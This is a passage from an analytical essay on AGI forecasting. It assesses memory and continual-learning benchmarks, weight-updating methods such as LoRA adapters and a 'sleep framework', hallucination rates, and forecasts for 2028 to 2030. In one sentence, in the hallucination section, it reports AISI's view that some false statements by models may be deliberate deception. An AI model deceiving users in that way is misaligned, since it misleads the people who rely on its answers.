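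The finding holds for Sonnet, but results for the other two models are mixed. With GPT-5.4, the full history earned a higher total reward than Mem0, but Mem0 matched its gain in the paper and was ahead on the leaderboard, and the margins of error are wide enough that either could be better. With Gemini, the notepad did better than the full history. ACE is the clearest failure. It cost $62.80 per run, more than three times as much as GPT-5.4 with its full history, and gained less than half as much.

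The low gains matter more than the ranking. Even the best system achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement, and it learned almost nothing in the poker, software and disease tasks. Systems often reached a wrong conclusion early and did not correct it despite feedback. GPT-5.4 with its full history gained almost nothing from earlier experience on the first problem after conditions changed, so nearly all of its improvement came from adapting to recent feedback.

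The benchmark also favours long contexts, because each task has between 12 and 120 problems. A history of that length is far more likely to fit in a context window than months of work, where Khoja and Hiscott expect this method to fail. The models are also fairly old, and in November the leaderboard still listed the same 12 systems as the paper. However, 杨 reports that Anthropic has tried newer models on the database task. Sonnet 4.6 mostly wrote down untested guesses, while Opus 5 recorded rules it had checked, and Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 gained significantly from their notes.

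Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* shows the same trend over longer tasks. A model plays an obscure board game ten times, and its score is the number of objectives it completes, out of 21, in the better of the last two playthroughs. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours. The software summarises older material several times per playthrough, so the model has to rely on notes for specific information. To measure learning, Epoch takes the model's score and subtracts what the same model scores when it plays only twice.

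In July 2026 the difference was zero or negative. By October, Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three. Models can therefore learn something useful from their own notes, which they could not do on this test a few months earlier. But the gains may level off with more playthroughs. Epoch had also tried 18 and stopped in September because the extra practice had little effect. An outside audit argued that the setup holds models back, for instance by not warning them before it summarises their context, and Epoch accepts that the test probably doesn't measure the most they can learn.

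### Changing the weights

Neither benchmark has tested the kind of memory that Khoja and Hiscott consider most likely to close the gap, which is a lasting change to the model's weights. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a LoRA adapter, a small add-on that stores what a model learns without altering the original weights. If W is a grid of weights with *d* rows and *d* columns, the adapter adds the product of two much thinner grids:

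W′ = W + AB

Here A has *d* rows and *r* columns, B has *r* rows and *d* columns, and *r* is small. With *d* = 4,096 and *r* = 16, the adapter has about 131,000 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. A system could train it on the day's conversations overnight and use the combined weights the next morning.

The main danger is catastrophic forgetting, which Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025), in *Introducing Nested Learning*, define as losing proficiency on old tasks while learning new ones. Training changes the weights to reduce errors on new examples, but old abilities depend on the same weights. An adapter leaves W intact, but the model's answers depend on the sum of W and the adapter, so a poorly trained adapter can make correct answers wrong. Later lessons can also overwrite earlier ones within the adapter. Removing the adapter restores the original model but erases everything the model has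 learned since.

Updating a model can cause forgetting, and the model may also learn very little from the update. Behrouz and colleagues tested this with questions about short passages that the model could no longer see. The model answered 31.9% correctly before training, 33.4% after ordinary training on a single passage, and 32.0% after training on 200 passages together.

Their sleep framework, which Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented in October 2026, tries to solve both problems. The model has a chain of memory blocks that update at different rates. Fast blocks hold recent material, and slow ones hold more settled knowledge. While "awake", the model takes in new information. Before a fast block updates and overwrites what it holds, the model stops taking input and goes through four steps:

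1. It calculates the fast block's new weights without applying them yet.
2. It adds a small module, similar to a LoRA adapter, to the next slower block.
3. It trains only that module, until the model with the new weights and the module behaves like the model before the update.
4. It applies the new weights and clears the modules that earlier sleeps added to the fast block, which makes room for new material.

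In the third step the old version of the model acts as teacher and the new version as student. Training maximises

(1 − α) × R − α × D

where R rewards the student for continuing a text as the teacher would, in both meaning and wording, and D measures how far the two versions' word probabilities differ. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Every other weight stays frozen during this step, which protects older knowledge.

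In the "dreaming" phase that follows, the model writes its own practice examples about the new material. It trains separate copies of itself on the most promising examples and learns to write more of the kind that improve a copy's performance. This phase produced most of the improvement in learning facts. With 200 passages, the model answered 46.2% of the questions correctly using the full method, 36.2% without dreaming, and 43.2% using SEAL, an earlier method that also trains a model on examples it writes itself. In the translation test, a version with three stages of consolidation learned Manchu and Kalamang one after the other and did almost as well as when it learned each alone.

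These results show that a model can move new knowledge into its weights with little forgetting, at least on a small scale. The models had roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, the translation test involved only two languages, and the model still got more than half of the questions about its 200 passages wrong. Behrouz and colleagues also report almost perfect scores on a test of finding facts in texts of up to 10 million tokens (words or parts of words), but they had trained their model for that test, whereas GPT-4 took it without preparation. An early version of the paper was public in September 2025, a month before the essay appeared. That supports Khoja and Hiscott's view that researchers already had promising ideas, but a year later the published evidence still came from small models.

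No leading lab appears to have released a model whose weights change through use. In presenting the sleep framework, Google Research described deployed language models as largely static, with a fixed knowledge cutoff. Anthropic released a feature also called dreaming to developers in May 2026, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reported, but it selects and reorganises written notes and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

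## How tractable the gaps are: three sizes of advance and a forecast for 2028 to 2030

Khoja and Hiscott sort the gaps by the size of advance each one needs. Business-as-usual research is incremental work with known methods. A standard breakthrough is a step like o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in 2024. A paradigm shift reshapes the whole field, as the pretrained Transformer did. Today's language models use this neural-network design and are trained in advance on huge amounts of text.

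| Gap | Points GPT-5 lost | Advance needed | Main evidence in the essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual processing | 6 | Business as usual | Rising scores on visual reasoning |
| Auditory processing | 4 | Business as usual | A startup is ahead of the large companies |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 3 | Business as usual | Models do well when puzzles come in words |
| Working memory | 6 | Business as usual | Memory for text is already good |
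| Speed | 7 | Business as usual | Speed and cost improve every year |
| Memory retrieval | 6 | Business as usual | Claude models hallucinate less than GPT-5 |
| Memory storage | 10 | Standard breakthrough | Labs are working on it and have ideas |

That leaves 32 points to ordinary research, ten to a standard breakthrough and none to a paradigm shift. The essay does not discuss the remaining point, which is for culture.

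Khoja and Hiscott have different kinds of evidence for different gaps. For vision, they can point to a trend. For hearing and hallucination, they can point to another developer that has already done better, which is arguably stronger evidence because it shows that a solution exists. For memory storage, they have only the opinions of people who run AI companies.

### Hallucination as a test case

Four of the six points GPT-5 lost on retrieval are for avoiding hallucinations. To earn them, a model without internet access must hallucinate on fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of very specific factual questions. Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30% in 2025. Anthropic's Claude models hallucinated much less often, though still more often than people do.

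A model can pass even if it can't answer many of the questions, provided it can usually tell which ones it would get wrong. Suppose it can answer 50 out of 100 correctly. If it guesses the rest and gets them all wrong, its hallucination rate is 50%. If it declines to answer 46 of them and guesses wrongly on four, the rate is 4% and it passes. The pass mark that Hendrycks and colleagues set has no minimum for correct answers, so a model that declined every question would also pass, although a sensible grader would reject that result.

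This makes the problem look fairly tractable. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), suggests that hallucination may result from training that rewards confident claims. If so, developers can change what they reward. AISI also notes that some false statements may be deliberate deception, which better calibration would not fix. In the Claude comparison, the essay does not give the share of questions each model answered correctly, so some of Claude's advantage may come from declining to answer more often.

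Khoja has since made a more specific forecast. In *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, Ren and Khoja (2025) put an 85% chance on hallucination being roughly a fixed problem by the end of 2028. But they would count a system that is connected to the internet and reliably cites its sources. The AGI definition disables search for this test, so the forecast could come true without models earning the four points. They would also accept a model that hallucinates about a hundredth as often as GPT-4. That would easily be enough on SimpleQA without tools, since a hundredth of any rate is at most 1%.

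Companies may also have little reason to solve the harder problem of reducing hallucination without search. If search and citations satisfy users, solving it would mainly improve a test score. Hallucination is still one of the essay's better-supported cases for business as usual, but companies may not finish the work even if it is tractable.

### Whether anyone can judge a breakthrough's size in advance

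Khoja and Hiscott compare the missing advance in memory with breakthroughs whose size became clear only afterwards. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the OpenAI co-founder described a case where the size of an advance was misjudged. In OpenAI's early years he worked on Universe, a project to build agents that used web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agents clicked at random and almost never earned a reward, so they had almost nothing to learn from. Karpathy now thinks the project came far too early, because such agents need to be built on a large language model. At the time, someone could easily have classed the problem as engineering, but it depended on a paradigm shift in another part of the field.

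It is also possible to overestimate how hard a gap is to close. Models' first scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games seemed to show a basic inability to learn new rules, but the best models had nearly solved the games within about half a year.

Patel's interview also contains a technical reason to suspect that memory needs a large advance. He compared how much information a model keeps from each token in training and in use. The 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 0.07 bits of weights per token. In the context window, the model keeps about 320 kilobytes per token, some 35 million times as much. Karpathy likened knowledge in the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the context window to working memory. If weights can hold only hazy recollections, the verbatim memory tests look very hard to pass by changing weights.

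The comparison is less discouraging than it seems. The figure for training is low because so much text shares the same weights, whereas a system that stores one user's experience has far less to fit in. A single adapter grid of the size described earlier, with 131,000 numbers at 16 bits each, holds about 2.1 million bits, or more than 500 bits per token for a story of 4,000 tokens. So capacity is probably not the obstacle. The harder problem is writing to the weights without damaging what they already hold.

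Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), also thinks that problem is solvable. In Sequoia Capital's October 2026 podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind his continual backprop algorithm. He has a commercial interest, because he co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously. He also thinks language models amount to only about a quarter of intelligence. His position shows that a person can be more optimistic than Khoja and Hiscott about forgetting while being much more pessimistic about AGI.

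The advance could also be smaller than a standard breakthrough. AISI lists two routes to learning on the job: larger or better-used context windows, and fast updates to a model's weights. The first is mostly ordinary engineering, and recent models' gains from using their own notes are some evidence for this route. AISI proposes judging progress on the second by whether self-updating models move from laboratory demonstrations into real applications. In May 2026, *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* still described changing weights after release as a research topic. A standard breakthrough is a reasonable middle guess, but the evidence allows for something smaller or larger.

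### What attention from the labs shows

The essay's other reason for optimism about memory is that leading companies are working on it. In August 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, named memory as a key missing capability, and Sam Altman of OpenAI remarked that people want it. These statements show that memory is important and that customers would pay for it, but they are very little evidence of how hard it is to build.

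Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested training models specifically to learn within their context, or even updating their weights as they process it, and said many ideas "very close to the ideas we have now" could perhaps work. This is more optimistic than the essay, since such ideas might not require a breakthrough. But he hedged the claim, and his company depends on investors' confidence.

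Such people have a better forecasting record than that might suggest. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that the public, expert forecasters and AI researchers had mostly expected too little. Company leaders had expected slightly too much, and what they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months. But these were short-range forecasts about AI progress in general, during a period when existing methods kept working, so they give less guidance about a problem that may need a new method.

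Money probably helps most where progress is easy to measure. AISI observes that models have reached expert level in fields such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check an answer and training can reward it. Software can check much of memory storage too, such as whether a model repeats a phone number correctly. It is much harder to score whether an assistant has become better at its job after six months. So the labs' attention is a better reason to expect good recall than to expect real learning on the job.

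The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes a scenario for 2030 in which this difference persists. In it, developers struggle with continual learning and progress slows. AI systems keep relevant memories and correct their errors on longer tasks, but they cannot reliably learn new skills.

### Khoja's forecast

Khoja put a 50% chance on a company publicly releasing a model with an AGI Score above 95% by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. When AI Frontiers reposted Khoja and Hiscott's essay, he added that the latest models had made him more confident in this forecast. He left both probabilities unchanged, so he seems to have meant that he trusted the numbers more, not that AGI had become more likely. He also wrote the threshold as 95 or more, which lowers the minimum score on memory storage from six points to five.

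In December 2025 Ren and Khoja also put an 80% chance on a major breakthrough in continual learning by the end of 2028. They describe a system that learns over weeks from mistakes and written feedback, and generally does not repeat those mistakes. Their test requires at least eight of the ten points for memory storage. Eight of those points are for recall, so a system with excellent recall could pass without learning from its mistakes. Even the system in the *International AI Safety Report*'s slow scenario might pass.

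Taking both forecasts at face value, let M mean that some system earns eight memory points by the end of 2028, and A that a company has released a model scoring at least 95 by then. The chance of both cannot exceed the chance of A, so:

P(M without A) = P(M) − P(M and A) ≥ 80% − 50% = 30%

The chance that somebody solves memory, as these tests define it, but no released model reaches 95 by the end of 2028 is therefore at least 30%. Even if somebody solves memory, the chance of such a model by then is at most 50/80, or about 63%. Khoja may not have intended the two forecasts to fit together exactly, since they are two months apart and the second has a co-author. They do fit the longer forecast well, because if that 30% chance all led to a released model reaching 95 in 2029 or 2030, the total would reach 80%.

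Delay explains part of the 30%. A laboratory could solve memory late in 2028, or build a model and not release it. But there is also very little room for failure on the other gaps, because a model must gain 38 of the 43 points that GPT-5 missed to reach 95. If it failed only the hallucination test and IntPhys 2, which uses videos of physically impossible events, it would lose four points for hallucination and two of the four for basic perception, and score 94.

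GPT-5 lost seven points on speed, and a gap that size could also keep a model from scoring 95. Khoja and Hiscott give speed only a short paragraph and expect ordinary work to close the gap. They may well be right, and a model with full marks everywhere else would need only two of the seven points to reach 95. If it also failed the hallucination test, it would need six. By emphasizing one breakthrough, the essay makes the rest of the work look easier than Khoja's own probabilities imply.

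### Karpathy's decade

Khoja and Hiscott present their forecast as an answer to Karpathy, who expected AGI to take about ten years. His list of what was missing is similar to theirs. He told Patel that agents were not intelligent enough, could not handle enough kinds of input, were poor at using computers and lacked continual learning. He agreed that the problems were "tractable" but called them difficult.

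He based the number on about 15 years of watching predictions succeed or fail, rather than on a separate estimate for each gap, and said that when he averaged it out, it felt like a decade. This method is openly intuitive, but assigning each gap to one of three sizes also takes judgment. In the same interview, Patel said he had no idea whether continual learning should take five, ten or 50 years.

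Karpathy was also forecasting something different: an agent that a company would employ as it would a person or an intern. A model could score 95 on the AGI definition and still be too unreliable to hire, so Khoja's 2028 and Karpathy's 2035 could both be right. The essay acknowledges that the definition may not match what Karpathy means, but concludes that AGI will probably come much sooner than such decade-long forecasts suggest.

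Even a paradigm shift might not take decades. Karpathy said he had lived through two or three shifts that changed the whole field, and that they came with surprising regularity. Two or three in 15 years is one every five to seven and a half years. Premise 5 of the essay, that AGI is years rather than decades away, could therefore still be true even if memory storage turned out harder than Khoja and Hiscott expect, though the next shift need not be about memory.

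### A different list of gaps

One day after the essay appeared, AISI published its own account of what AI still lacked. *Understanding AI Trajectories*, the underlying report by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, identifies eight indicators of progress. AISI's summary discusses the limitations under six headings, which only partly overlap with the abilities on which GPT-5 lost points.

| AISI's heading | Example from 2025 | Nearest test in the AGI definition | Points GPT-5 lost there |
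|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that are hard to verify | Strategic decisions with slow results | Writing | 0 |
| Tasks that take people a long time | People stay ahead on tasks of more than a few hours | Planning | 0 |
| Complex environments | A vending machine run by Claude made no profit | None | – |
| Reliability | Models are confidently wrong | Hallucination | 4 |
| Adaptability | Models do not learn on the job | Memory storage and card sorting | 11 |
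| Original insight | AI-written papers recycle old ideas | None | – |

Both lists include hallucination and continual learning. Perception has no heading in AISI's summary, although GPT-5 lost ten points on vision and hearing alone. Conversely, four of AISI's six headings correspond to no lost points. GPT-5 gets full marks for planning under the AGI definition because it can schedule a trip between three cities, a much simpler task than managing a project for a month.

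The main reason is that AISI asked a different question, namely what prevents AI from automating most cognitive labour. AISI mostly interviewed experts who think scaling up language models may be enough, so its list doesn't come from unusual pessimism. These experts still named obstacles that the AGI definition hardly tests. More sceptical lists add efficiency (learning from a few examples, as people do) and generalisation to situations unlike anything in training. Both would probably affect how well a system learns a new job, but the AGI Score has no separate line for either.

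Some of AISI's entries are already out of date. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, describes AI as beginning to work at the frontier of human science, sometimes autonomously. As a co-founder of Anthropic, Clark has a stake in AI progress, but his account is hard to reconcile with AISI's picture of systems that recycle existing ideas. AISI also cited research showing that the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. It noted that this trend would reach month-long tasks, at 50% reliability, by 2030.

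### What a high score would predict

A model that closed every gap in the essay would match an educated adult on the tests, but Hendrycks and colleagues do not claim that it would transform the economy. They distinguish AGI from "Replacement AI", which would do almost all work, including physical work, better and more cheaply than people, and from "Recursive AI", which would carry out AI research from start to finish without human input and produce much better systems. Effects on research or the economy could begin before a model reaches 95, because a model with an uneven profile can still be extremely useful. By the time of the essay, the best language models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, even though GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage.

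Ren and Khoja's forecast for mathematics suggests where an uneven profile of abilities might start to matter. They gave a 40% chance that by the end of 2028, public AI tools would do better original research than most mathematicians in every area of the subject. By their criteria, the answer is no if there are even a few niche areas where AI cannot do research, for instance because those areas require continual learning or good perception, so a model could produce major results in many fields and still fall short.

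The gaps might also close sooner than the essay forecasts if AI systems can speed up AI research despite their weaknesses, because they might then help find the missing breakthrough in memory. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (November 2026), Patel said he expected superintelligence by 2030, even though he argued that models lacked basic learning abilities and were less productive as a result.

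Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, accepts the first half of this argument. He expects AI to become superhuman at the engineering needed to train models, which will make experiments much easier. But he doubts that this will make models dramatically different, and thinks good ideas will become more valuable as engineering gets easier. If he is right, the 32 points in the business-as-usual category should come faster, but memory storage could still need a new idea.

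Forecasters disagree about how far this acceleration will go. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance that rapid self-improvement would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Surpassing every human expert is a much higher standard than matching an educated adult, yet Kokotajlo considers it more likely than Khoja considers a score of 95 by nearly the same date.

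The AGI Score cannot settle this dispute because nobody has worked out how its parts relate to research speed or economic output. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls for a full mapping between the abilities in the AGI definition and the indicators governments need to make decisions. It also cautions against letting any indicator automatically trigger a fixed response, because AI has already passed professional exams and other thresholds that once seemed remarkable.
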